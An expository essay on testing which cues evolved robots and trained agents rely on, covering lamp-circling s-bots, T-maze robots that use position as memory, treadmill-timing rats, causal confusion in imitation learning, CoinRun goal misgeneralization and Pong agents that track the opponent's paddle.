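Fruit-fly larvae can find darker areas from changes in brightness over time alone. Zhu, Herrera and colleagues tested them in an arena where the light was equally bright everywhere at any moment, but its brightness depended on where the larva was. The larvae turned more often when the brightness had been increasing for a while. This shows that a small nervous system can use gradual changes in brightness, but not that the robots do.

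There are good reasons to doubt that a 1% drift would be a usable clock. If the controller reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves 1 cm between readings, so it may detect the band up to 1 cm late. A robot that starts at 49 cm instead of 50 cm gets a reading 4.1% higher, equivalent to two laps of drift, so the rule would make it leave immediately. Heading also affects the reading. If a sensor's response falls off with the cosine of the angle to the lamp, and the lamp is at 45 degrees to it, a one-degree turn changes the reading by about 1.7%. Random noise is less of a problem, because a neuron with a time constant of 5 seconds would average 5% noise on every reading down to about 0.5%, though the controller would then need internal state after all.

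A larger drift would make the light reading a better clock. At a drift of 5% per lap, the reading rises by 10.8% per lap, and a 1 cm error in starting distance changes the lap estimate by only 0.4 of a lap. Measuring the robots' paths is a sensible first step. If their distance from the lamp does not change consistently during circling, that rules out a light clock based on drift without any clamping.

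In a physical arena, an off-centre lamp could provide another cue. If the lamp is 1 cm off centre, a robot that follows the band exactly will sense the light rise to 4.1% above its value at the average distance and fall to 3.9% below it once per lap. A controller could count laps by this rise and fall even without drift. In a simulator the lamp is usually exactly in the centre, so a controller evolved there could not have come to rely on this cue.

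### Predictions for four cues

Changing the conditions during circling distinguishes the candidate cues much more clearly than the clamps. The table below shows when the invented robot would leave the closed band if it relied on each cue alone. The times are constructed, not measured in an experiment. The robot starts at exactly 50 cm, uses its floor sensor to stay on the band, drifts inwards by 1% per lap, and normally leaves after 40 seconds.

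| Change | Elapsed time | Distance travelled | Accumulated floor signal | Light level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Both wheels at half speed | 40 s | 80 s | 40 s | 80 s |
| Lamp 10% brighter | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s | At once |
| Band radius doubled | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s | Never |
| Light reading frozen | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s | Never |
| Floor signal 20% weaker | 40 s | 40 s | 50 s | 40 s |

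Elapsed time and accumulated floor signal give identical predictions in every row but the last, because adding up a constant signal is one way to measure time. The predictions differ when the band is paler or darker. The figure of 50 seconds assumes a neuron without a leak. A leaky neuron that normally reaches 0.5 after 40 seconds of an input of 1 has a time constant of 57.7 seconds, and would take about 57 seconds to reach 0.5 with an input of 0.8.

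Much smaller changes would also work, because the departure times in the light column are so sensitive. If the robot relies on light, a lamp 1% brighter would bring its departure forward from 40 seconds to about 25, and moving the band outwards by 1 cm would delay it to about 103. Neither change should affect a robot that relies on any of the other cues, and both are too small to disrupt the robot just by being unfamiliar.

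Freezing the light needs some care because the robot also steers by it. In a simulator, the experimenter can keep the part of the reading that depends on heading and fix only the part that depends on distance:

$$L_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{P}{r_0^2}\,g(\theta)$$

Here $r_0$ is the robot's distance from the lamp when it starts circling, $\theta$ is the direction of the lamp relative to the sensor, and $g$ describes how the sensor's response depends on that direction. The robot can still use the light to steer, but drifting closer no longer makes the reading rise. With a physical robot, the experimenter could borrow the approach Zhu and colleagues used for larvae. A camera would track the robot, and a computer would multiply the lamp's output by $(r/r_0)^2$. At 49.5 cm, for example, it would dim the lamp by 2%. This works for only one robot at a time.

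For the speed test, the distance column assumes that the controller can sense how far the robot has actually gone. An s-bot has encoders that measure its movements, but in the lesion analysis, the neurons with a named sensor take their input from light, floor, proximity or sound. A controller without encoder input could still estimate distance by adding up its own motor commands. If the experimenter halves the wheel speed without changing those commands, such a controller would leave after 40 seconds, as if it relied on elapsed time. Also halving the commands fed back to the network would distinguish it from a controller that does rely on elapsed time.

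The task ultimately depends on whether the robot has gone all the way round the lamp, and none of the four cues measures this directly. A robot that relies on elapsed time leaves after 64% of a lap if its speed is halved or the radius of its circle is doubled, and it then misses a narrow gap in 36% of trials. A controller that added up how far the robot had turned would avoid both errors, since every lap is a turn of 360 degrees whatever the speed or radius. It would leave after 80 seconds in either test and always complete its 1.3 laps. Elapsed time, the cue the designers had in mind, is itself a confounded cue for a completed lap, because the time a lap takes depends on speed and radius.

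### Running the tests on robots that signal

In a group that uses sound, a robot may leave before its own wait is over because it has heard the other one. The pair then leaves when the first robot signals. If each robot's time varies independently around 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the first signal comes after about 37 seconds on average. This fits Ampatzis and colleagues' conclusion that signalling evolved because it made the decision fast and robust. In a chapter on the same task, Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2010) note that robots that do not cooperate can in principle be equally successful.

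The second robot can confound a test of the timing cue. If the experimenter slows down only one robot, the tone from the normal robot will make both leave the band at the usual time, and the slowed robot will seem to rely on elapsed time. Testing a single robot avoids this, provided that it still leaves the band without hearing another robot. If it does not, the experimenter can record when its sound output passes the threshold.

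The trials should take place in environment B, where the robot has to make the decision without a gap. The measure should be departure time rather than success, because a robot that leaves environment B far too early still gets the right answer. With a standard deviation of 5 seconds, ten trials per condition would be enough to distinguish 40 seconds from 50. Trials also have to run well beyond the normal departure time, or a robot that leaves after 103 seconds will look like one that never leaves.

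The tests with real s-bots give some reason to doubt the light clock, but they don't rule it out. Ampatzis and colleagues report almost perfect results with four robots, whose light sensors are unlikely to agree with each other, and with the simulator, to within 1%. A controller that relied on the exact light level would probably have mistimed its departure. However, only an early departure in environment A would have shown up as an error, and calibration could have hidden the sensor differences.

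In the same trials, robots that left the band after hearing a tone ignored their sensors and collided with any robot in their way, a problem that had not appeared in the tests with two robots. The researchers suggest that the controllers had not evolved to handle this situation because it never arose during evolution. Any change to the floor, lamp or speed must therefore come before the robot starts to leave, since a later change may have no effect whichever cue the robot used.

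Another test is to run two trials in quick succession. Suppose the leaky neuron with a time constant of 57.7 seconds has just reached 0.5. The experimenter lifts the robot off the band for 10 seconds, and without input the neuron's activity falls to 0.42. The experimenter then puts the robot back at 50 cm without resetting the network. The neuron reaches 0.5 again in only about 8.5 seconds, so the robot leaves far too early. A robot that relies on the current light level would circle for the full 40 seconds, because nothing remains from the previous trial.

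An early second departure would be strong evidence of internal state. A second departure at the normal time would be ambiguous, because a controller can also evolve a way to reset itself. In *Evolving Neural Mechanisms for an Iterated Discrimination Task*, Tuci, Ampatzis and Dorigo (2005) evolved a robot that had to decide on each of a series of trials whether it could reach the lamp, and its earlier experience did not disrupt later decisions. In g2, N3's activity falls at the gap, which suggests how a reset might work, and lifting a robot off the band could have the same effect. Putting the robot directly back at its starting distance, with no break in the floor signal, would make an accidental reset less likely.

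## When movement or position takes the place of memory

A controller can pass a test of memory or timing without internal state if the robot's position, heading or path carries the information. In the hypothetical light clock for the lamp-circling robots, the robot's distance from the lamp carried this information. The robot produces such a cue by moving, so removing objects from the arena or clamping neurons may not reveal it. The experimenter usually has to interfere with the movement as well.

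### The delayed turn

A robot drives along a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and later reaches a T-junction where it has to turn towards the side the light was on. Nick Jakobi's T-maze is one version of this task. A reactive controller can solve it without internal state, even though the light is out of view by the time the robot reaches the junction. The controller steers towards the light when it is visible and otherwise keeps the nearer wall at a constant distance.

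If the light is on the left, the first rule takes the robot to the left side of the corridor. Once the light is behind the robot, the second rule keeps it beside the left wall. At the junction this wall turns left, and the robot follows it. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, credit Ziemke and Thieme with demonstrating a solution of this kind in 2002.

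Let $x_t$ be the robot's position and heading, $\ell_t$ the light reaching its sensors, $s_t$ its sensor readings and $a_t$ its motor command. Then

$$s_t = g(x_t, \ell_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

The controller $\pi$ has no internal state, but $x_t$ depends on every earlier command and so on the light the robot sensed earlier. Once the light is out of view, $\ell_t$ is the same whichever side the light was on, but $x_t$ still differs.

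This kind of memory also corrects small errors. If somebody pushes the robot 2 cm away from the left wall, it steers back, but if they push it across to the right wall, it follows that wall and turns right.

### Four destinations without internal state

Following a wall solves the simple T-maze, so Carvalho and Nolfi used a double T-maze with two junctions in a row and four destinations. Two green objects stood along the first corridor, each on the left or the right. The side of the first object indicated the correct turn at the first junction, and the side of the second object indicated the correct turn at the second junction. The simulated robot was 17 cm across. It started each trial with a random heading, and the corridor lengths varied.

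The researchers evolved three kinds of network, ten times each. The first was reactive, the second had six neurons whose output depended partly on their own earlier activity, and the third also had recurrent connections between those neurons. They then moved the best robot of each kind, in the middle of a trial, to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination. Sometimes they also held it there for one or three seconds.

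| Network of the best robot | Success if undisturbed | Recovery if released at once | Recovery after 1 s | Recovery after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 71.7% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Neurons with internal state | 92.8% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Internal state and recurrent connections | 96.3% | 60% | 20% | None |

The reactive robot did much better than the 25% success rate expected from choosing a destination at random. After two objects on the right, it moved to the far right of the corridor, turned right at the first junction, stayed on the right in the next corridor and turned right again. After an object on the right and then one on the left, it moved right and then back to the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but from the middle this turn took it to the left side of the next corridor, and it turned left at the second junction.

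Carvalho and Nolfi also started this robot at the end of the first corridor, up to 40 cm either side of the centre and at various headings. Its destination depended mainly on its position and to a lesser extent on its heading. This is good evidence that position was enough to determine the route, because the robot had not passed the green objects.

A higher success rate does not show that a robot remembers the objects internally. The second robot's internal state seems to have raised its success rate well above the reactive robot's, but when the researchers moved it, it went to the destination that matched its new position in 98% of cases, as the reactive robot did. Its internal state helped in other ways, such as by making its position vary less as it approached the first object, so that it responded to the object more reliably. These comparisons concern only the best robots. Across all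 ten runs, the three kinds of network did not differ significantly in performance.

The third robot's internal state served as a backup, often guiding it back to its earlier path after a displacement. Holding the robot still for three seconds at the new position removed this ability, either because the internal activity faded or because readings from the new position overwrote it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by holding the robot at its original position for three seconds, then moving it and releasing it at once. If the activity fades by itself, the robot should again fail to recover.

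### A T-maze robot with memory in one neuron

Blynel's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* describes a robot that did carry information between trials inside its network. A simulated Khepera had to find a reward zone in one arm of a T-maze and then return to it in four more trials. It had 360 control steps for the first trial and 180 for each later trial, which left no time to explore both arms again. In the later trials, a poison zone in the wrong arm killed any robot that entered it. The robot drove up the stem again in each trial, so its final position in one trial could not guide it in the next, but its network kept its activity between trials.

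Six of the ten evolutionary runs produced a controller with the maximum score of 20, and the other four reached about 16. Blynel recorded the neurons of one successful controller, which turned right by default. One hidden neuron, H2, ended the first trial at −1.27 if the reward was on the left and at 2.11 if it was on the right. The other three hidden neurons behaved similarly in both cases.

To test whether H2 mattered, Blynel ran the robot 51 times, each with a different starting value for H2 between −2.5 and 2.5 and every other neuron at zero. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. H2's starting value can therefore determine the turn, which the recordings alone could not show.

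The test shows where the information is held at the start of the trial, but not where it is held at the junction. In principle, H2 could have steered the robot towards one side of the stem and then faded, so that the robot's position determined the turn. Resetting H2 just before the junction would test this. If the robot still turned correctly, its position or another neuron would have to be carrying the information by then.

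Carvalho and Nolfi report that Blynel and Floreano (2003) evolved robots that remembered the target's location over several trials in a simple T-maze, but not in a double one. Blynel and Floreano's robots had to remember a location from earlier trials, whereas Carvalho and Nolfi's robots passed the relevant objects in every trial. The two double mazes therefore test different kinds of memory, and success in one is weak evidence about the other.

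### Networks that timed by moving their gaze

Position can also serve as a clock. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained networks to reproduce a time interval on a simulated screen. After the agent looked at a central cross, a red "Ready" cue flashed, followed 10 to 100 frames (167 to 1,667 milliseconds) later by a yellow "Set" cue. The agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a green target, and it earned a reward if its wait was close enough to the delay.

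The researchers compared two kinds of agent, each trained from 15 random starting points. One had a recurrent (LSTM) layer of 128 units, which can retain information from earlier frames. The other had a feedforward layer of the same size and no internal state. The recurrent agent learned the task almost perfectly and also handled intervals it had not been trained on. The feedforward agent learned more slowly but still matched the intervals fairly well. Its waits varied more and were biased towards the middle of the range, and it did worse with untrained intervals.

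After "Ready", the feedforward agent's gaze followed much the same path in every trial. When "Set" appeared, the gaze left this path and followed another to the target. The longer the delay, the further the gaze had moved along the first path, and the longer the second path was. Because the image changed with the direction of gaze, each new frame indicated how far the agent had got. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", from stigmergy, in which insects and other agents coordinate through changes they make to their surroundings.

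The recurrent agent's gaze stayed near the cross until "Set". The activity of its recurrent units, summarised as a single curve, rose during the delay and then fell back to its starting level at about the time the agent had to respond.

The evidence for the gaze clock is a set of recorded paths. Such paths are usually weak evidence of reliance, but they are considerably stronger here because a network without internal state has to act on its current image, and nothing else on the screen showed how much time had passed. The recorded paths are less conclusive for the recurrent agent. Its gaze moved steadily towards the target after "Set", so gaze position might have helped it time the second interval.

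Freezing the gaze would test both agents. If the delay is 60 frames and the experimenter stops all eye movement for 20 of them, the feedforward agent's gaze at "Set" will be where it normally is after 40 frames, so the agent should wait about 40 frames. An agent that counts internally should still wait about 60. Freezing the recurrent agent's gaze for 20 frames after "Set" would show whether it catches up or arrives 20 frames late.

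Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. It could either mark an interval or do nothing, and the next frame appeared whatever it did. Its actions could not change what it saw, so it could not use its position or path to keep time.

The trained agent still did the task with other videos, including a blank one, so it did not depend on changes in the picture. Most of its recurrent units oscillated with a period of four frames, and the oscillations were strongest in units with large weights for the "mark" action. The oscillations suggest how the agent kept time, but this evidence is correlational. The blank video is stronger evidence that the timing was internal. The researchers trained separate agents for targets of two, three, four and five frames, so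 the result covers only very short intervals.

### Rats that used a treadmill as a clock

Animals with plenty of internal state can also time intervals by moving. Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, put rats on a walled treadmill 90 cm long, with a spout at the front that delivered sugar water. At the start of each trial, the belt started carrying the rat backwards at 10 cm per second, and the rat had to wait at least 7 seconds before crossing a light beam 10 cm from the spout. If it crossed too early, the belt kept running for up to 10 more seconds. The apparatus ignored crossings in the first 1.5 seconds, so a rat could start at the front without penalty.

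Most of the 54 rats developed a routine in which they started near the spout, stayed almost still until the belt had carried them to the rear wall, and then ran straight to the front. After about 15 daily sessions, they usually arrived just after 7 seconds. Fourteen rats did not develop the routine, and they arrived earlier and at more variable times.

If the belt carries the rat back a distance $d$ at speed $v$, and the rat runs at speed $u$ relative to the belt, the routine takes

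$$t = \frac{d}{v} + \frac{d}{u-v}$$

If $d = 65$ cm and $u = 75$ cm per second (invented but plausible values), the routine takes 7.5 seconds at normal belt speed. Changing the belt speed distinguishes the routine from an internal clock.

| Belt speed | Arrival by the routine | Arrival by an internal clock set to 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | 13.9 s | 7.5 s |
| 10 cm/s | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 11.5 cm/s | 6.7 s | 7.5 s |
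| 20 cm/s | 4.4 s | 7.5 s |
| 30 cm/s | 3.6 s | 7.5 s |

Safaie and colleagues ran this test on 14 trained rats, choosing a random speed between 5 and 30 cm per second for each trial. The share of correct trials fell by 19 to 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and the results at each speed suggest that the rats kept using their routine. Ten new rats trained with random speeds from the beginning never learned to wait as long as the others. They were most likely to arrive within a second of the target when the belt moved at 11.5 cm per second, a speed at which the routine takes about the right time.

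In another test, the researchers switched on the beam as soon as the belt started, so a rat waiting in the usual starting position at the spout made an immediate error. Seven trained rats kept following the same path, and their performance dropped sharply. Eight rats trained under this rule from the start never became as accurate as the original group.

Shortening the wait to 3.5 seconds made the routine too slow at the normal belt speed. Relative to the target time, the timing of rats trained this way varied more than the original group's. Three of the seven ran to the back and returned, and their timing varied less than that of the four that turned round in the middle. Another group had the same 3.5-second wait but a belt moving at 20 cm per second. The ride to the rear wall again took about the right time, and this group's timing was less variable.

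The researchers also trained ten rats on a treadmill that never moved. Their timing was poor, and they generally did better in sessions when they moved further along it. Six of these rats later trained on the moving belt and learned no faster than beginners, despite weeks of practice with a 7-second wait. This is good evidence that they had not learned a sense of 7 seconds that they could use in both versions.

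Safaie and colleagues conclude that the rats could not rely on a purely internal clock. The experiments support this for these tasks and this amount of training, but another task or longer training might lead rats to use an internal clock. The researchers do not dispute that the routine needs the brain, and cite their earlier finding that inactivating the striatum, a brain region involved in controlling movement, made rats less accurate in a similar task.

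Other experiments suggest that internal activity can play a larger part. Neuroscience News reports that Zidan Yang, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found that signals used to time movements flow from the motor cortex to the striatum, where they accumulate. Silencing the motor cortex paused the timer, and silencing the striatum reset it. The pause alone would not rule out a clock based on movement, because silencing the motor cortex might also interrupt a movement routine. The experimenter would have to check what the animal's body was doing at the time.

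Movements can contain information about time even when they are not used to keep it. In *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing*, mice on a ball-shaped treadmill waited between two smells, and their running increased earlier when they expected a short delay. But the study found that running did not explain the timing-related activity in the hippocampus. Someone who saw only the running could have mistaken it for the cause of the animals' timing.

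### Moving the robot and resetting the network

The most useful tests put position and internal state in conflict. Suppose a robot in the simple T-maze has passed a light on its left but not yet reached the junction. The table gives the expected turn if the robot relies only on position or only on internal state.

| Change before the junction | Relies on position | Relies on internal state |
|---|---|---|
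| None | Left | Left |
| Move the robot to the right wall | Right | Left |
| Reset the network to its starting state | Left | Default turn |
| Insert the network state from a trial with the light on the right | Left | Right |
| Keep the robot in the middle of the corridor with guide rails | Default turn | Left |

Inserting a state from another trial is usually better than a reset, because a reset leads to the default turn, which may happen to be correct. Blynel's robot turned right by default, so resetting it after a reward on the right would not have changed which way it turned.

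To control for handling, the experimenter should sometimes pick the robot up and put it back in exactly the same place. Heading needs a separate test, because a robot that relies on it may pass every test in which it is only moved sideways. For this test, the experimenter turns the robot on the spot by, say, 20 degrees.

If the robot still turns left after either change alone, the experimenter should combine the two in one trial, in case one source is a backup for the other. The internal state of Carvalho and Nolfi's recurrent robot steered it back to its earlier position after a displacement, so an experimenter who looked only at the final turn might conclude that position did not matter. The experimenter could use guide rails to keep the robot beside the new wall and see whether it still turned correctly without returning to its old path.

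### Whether this is a fault

Carvalho and Nolfi cite Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012) as arguing that reactive solutions like these are local optima, meaning that every small change makes them worse, which prevents better solutions that use memory from evolving. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) made a similar argument. The remedies proposed in these papers were to reward short-term memory directly or to use novelty search, which selects for behaviour that differs from what has already evolved.

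Carvalho and Nolfi disagree, arguing that this strategy, which they call "cognitive offloading", is often more robust. A robot that follows a wall can use the same rules in corridors and at junctions, whereas one that turns according to its internal state has to override its obstacle avoidance at the right moment, using only noisy distance readings. They also expect evolution to favour robots that start preparing for a turn early. If a robot starts preparing as soon as it passes the green object, there is no delay that requires memory.

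They tested the trap argument by making offloading harder. In corridors only 29 cm wide, the robots had little room to use their position in place of memory, and most of the best robots could reach only one of the four destinations. Random sideways shifts and turns throughout evolution also lowered performance. These results are good evidence that blocking offloading does not automatically produce memory, but weaker evidence that memory itself is hard to evolve. Both changes also make steering harder, since a 17 cm robot has only 6 cm to spare on each side of the narrow corridor and random shifts push it off course.

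Their stronger claim is that offloading helps memory to evolve. In its favour, robots that experienced random shifts in only half of their trials did significantly better than robots that experienced them in every trial. The best of them usually recovered from a displacement even after three seconds. But these robots also faced an easier task overall. In another set of runs, robots evolved without shifts for 2,000 generations and with them for the next 2,000. They had plenty of time to learn offloading first, but did not differ significantly from robots that experienced shifts from the start. This result does not support the claim, although with ten runs of each kind, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

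For a designer, the important question is which disturbances the robot will meet in use. Suppose one controller relies on position and turns correctly in 96% of undisturbed trials, but in only 5% of trials in which somebody pushes it across the corridor. Another relies on internal state and is right in 85% of trials either way. If a share $q$ of trials includes a push, the two do equally well when

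$$0.96(1-q) + 0.05q = 0.85, \qquad q \approx 0.12$$

The controller that relies on position is the better choice below about 12%, and the one that relies on internal state is better above it. Other disturbances favor the controller that relies on position. For example, if the robot's computer restarts halfway along the corridor, the network loses its state, but the robot is still beside the correct wall.

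The same reasoning applies to calling the strategy a shortcut. Position is a confounded cue here because a push can make it stop matching the earlier light. A reset or noise can do the same to internal activity. A designer who objects only to position therefore needs a reason to expect pushes or changes to the corridor.

A researcher studying internal memory has a stronger objection, because a robot that succeeds by following a wall has not used internal memory, however reliable it is. A working robot can combine the two kinds of memory. The best robot evolved with shifts in half the trials used both, and in undisturbed trials it did not differ significantly from the best recurrent robot evolved without shifts.

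## Finding the cue in policies trained on images and demonstrations

The evolved controllers had so few inputs that an experimenter could list them all. The Khepera robot that returned to its charger had twelve, and the networks on the Sussex gantry took their visual input from three patches of the camera image. A policy that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 numbers at each step, and its network can have billions of weights. Clamping one pixel would reveal almost nothing, because a cue such as a cup covers hundreds of pixels and covers different ones whenever it moves.

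The candidate cues therefore have to be things in the scene: objects and their positions, the background, the lighting, the camera's viewpoint and, if the policy takes written instructions, the words. The experimenter changes one of these and keeps the rest the same, as with the lamp above the charger. However, the list is more likely to be incomplete, because a large network can use visual patterns that nobody has a name for.

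### A brake light that predicts braking

In imitation learning, the demonstrator's own actions can produce a misleading cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images of the road and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. If the dashboard is masked in those images, the policy learns to brake for pedestrians instead and drives well.

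The car example is hypothetical, but a small calculation shows why training could favour the light. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misreads 3% of frames matches the driver in 97%. But once the copying policy is in control, it never starts to brake, because the light is off and only braking would turn it on.

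*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this failure the "latching problem" and treats the hazard as a hidden common cause. The pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, which turned on the light, and is also making the driver brake now. Testing the policy on more recordings of the driver would not reveal the problem, because the driver is still the one operating the brake in them.

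De Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an extra input in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a symbol on the screen showed the demonstrator's last action. The comparison policies had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations, but they got random noise in place of the previous action in the control tasks and the original screen in the games.

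Every policy predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. Policies trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted held-back actions better than the policy without it but played worse. Because the two conditions differed only in the added cue, these results are good evidence that the cue caused the failures. Changing the symbol during play would directly measure how much a trained policy relied on it.

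De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors on driving in the video game GTA V. Only one of the two policies received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

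De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. The results fit the explanation, but past positions contain information besides the previous action, and the number of collisions varied widely. Changing only the recorded speed or steering would be a more specific test.

### Searching for the cue with masks

De Haan and colleagues also developed a way to search for the right cues automatically. They trained one network to act on any subset of its input variables:

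$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $X$ is a list of $n$ variables, $G$ is a mask of $n$ zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero hides the variable. They then ran the policy with different masks and used linear regression to estimate how much each variable helped or harmed the total reward. With 30 variables there are over a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 31 numbers. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trials were enough to find the correct variables.

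A screen image has no ready-made variables, so for Pong they trained another network to compress each frame into 30 numbers. To check the search, they replaced the numbers it had labelled irrelevant with random values and turned all 30 back into an image. The symbol for the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same. When they replaced the same quantity of randomly chosen numbers instead, the ball and paddles changed too.

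The method depends on each variable standing for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables, the average reward after the search fell from −137 to −145, or from −140 to −165 when they used the demonstrator's answers to choose the mask. A linear regression, like a weighted sum of lesion effects, cannot represent two interchangeable cues. The search also finds the variables a policy should use, which may differ from those an existing policy relies on.

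*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this explanation and attributes such failures to limited data. The braking example supports this to some extent. Only one frame in 200 shows the driver starting to brake, so 10,000 frames contain 50 such frames. With many more such frames, a flexible network could learn that the pedestrian, not the light, predicts when the driver starts to brake. Some policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments also caught up when they had more demonstrations, which fits the limited-data explanation. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, but not for finding the cue in a finished policy. Either way, switching the light by hand while the road stays the same would show whether the policy relies on it.

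### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they put the coin at random places in new levels, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

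The agents could still play, so unfamiliar images are an unlikely explanation. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, so an agent's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated one by counting how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

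The agent could still have been heading either for the end wall or simply to the right after the coin was moved, because the wall was at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as the agent's destination but does not identify a visual cue for moving right. There may not be one, since a policy that moves right by default and responds only to obstacles would behave the same way.

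The training method also used a critic, which estimates future reward from the current image. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no significant difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going. Someone who tested only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

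Another experiment tested whether an agent relied on colour or shape. Changing the object's position could not separate these cues. The agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. At test time, the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It therefore favoured colour over shape in this test, though it might still have used shape if nothing yellow had been there.

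### Pong agents and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In the Atari version, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights every 10 frames over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore position its own paddle almost equally well by following the ball or the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

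Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by using agents whose decisions a person can read. One part of the agent lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose the action. In the example they inspected, the tree used the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

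They then tested these agents, and ordinary deep networks, in a version of Pong in which the opponent still played but was invisible. The ordinary agents had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, compared with 14.6 for people and −20.7 for random play. On the scale that Delfosse and colleagues use, this is

$$100 \times \frac{16.4-(-20.7)}{14.6-(-20.7)} \approx 105$$

where random play scores 0 and human play 100. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before.

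Delfosse and colleagues showed that the task was still possible by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the readable agents, which could then play both versions. For the deep networks, however, hiding the opponent is a removal test, and the missing paddle might have disrupted them for some other reason.

Another version of the game reduces this doubt because the opponent's paddle stays on the screen. Whenever the ball moves towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory with its previous value, so the paddle stops. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowered performance. Recording the agent's movements would provide stronger evidence. If the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, its own paddle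 should stay level with the stopped one while the ball goes past.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a problem very similar to the one Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. In a custom version of Pong, agents learned to beat an opponent that always tracked the ball, but they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. That paper also suggested that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an indicator of the ball's position.

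Blüml and colleagues later tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most variations made the game easier or changed only its appearance. In one, the cars on a road the player must cross stand still. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the variations. In their online study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. They adapted far better than the agents.

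Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The comparison with people shows that the variations are not simply harder. But even an easier game can produce unfamiliar images, and a lower score does not show which cue the agent had used. The Pong result is more specific because the researchers tested a particular cue by changing it.

### What saliency maps can show

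A saliency map marks the parts of an image that seem to matter to a policy, often by calculating the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $f$ is the output, such as the strength of the command to turn left. Other methods blur or cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes.

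A slope describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of removing an object. Suppose $x$ is the brightness of a lamp and $z$ the brightness of a wall, both between 0 and 1, and a policy's output is

$$f = \sigma\bigl(10(x-0.5)\bigr) + 0.1z$$

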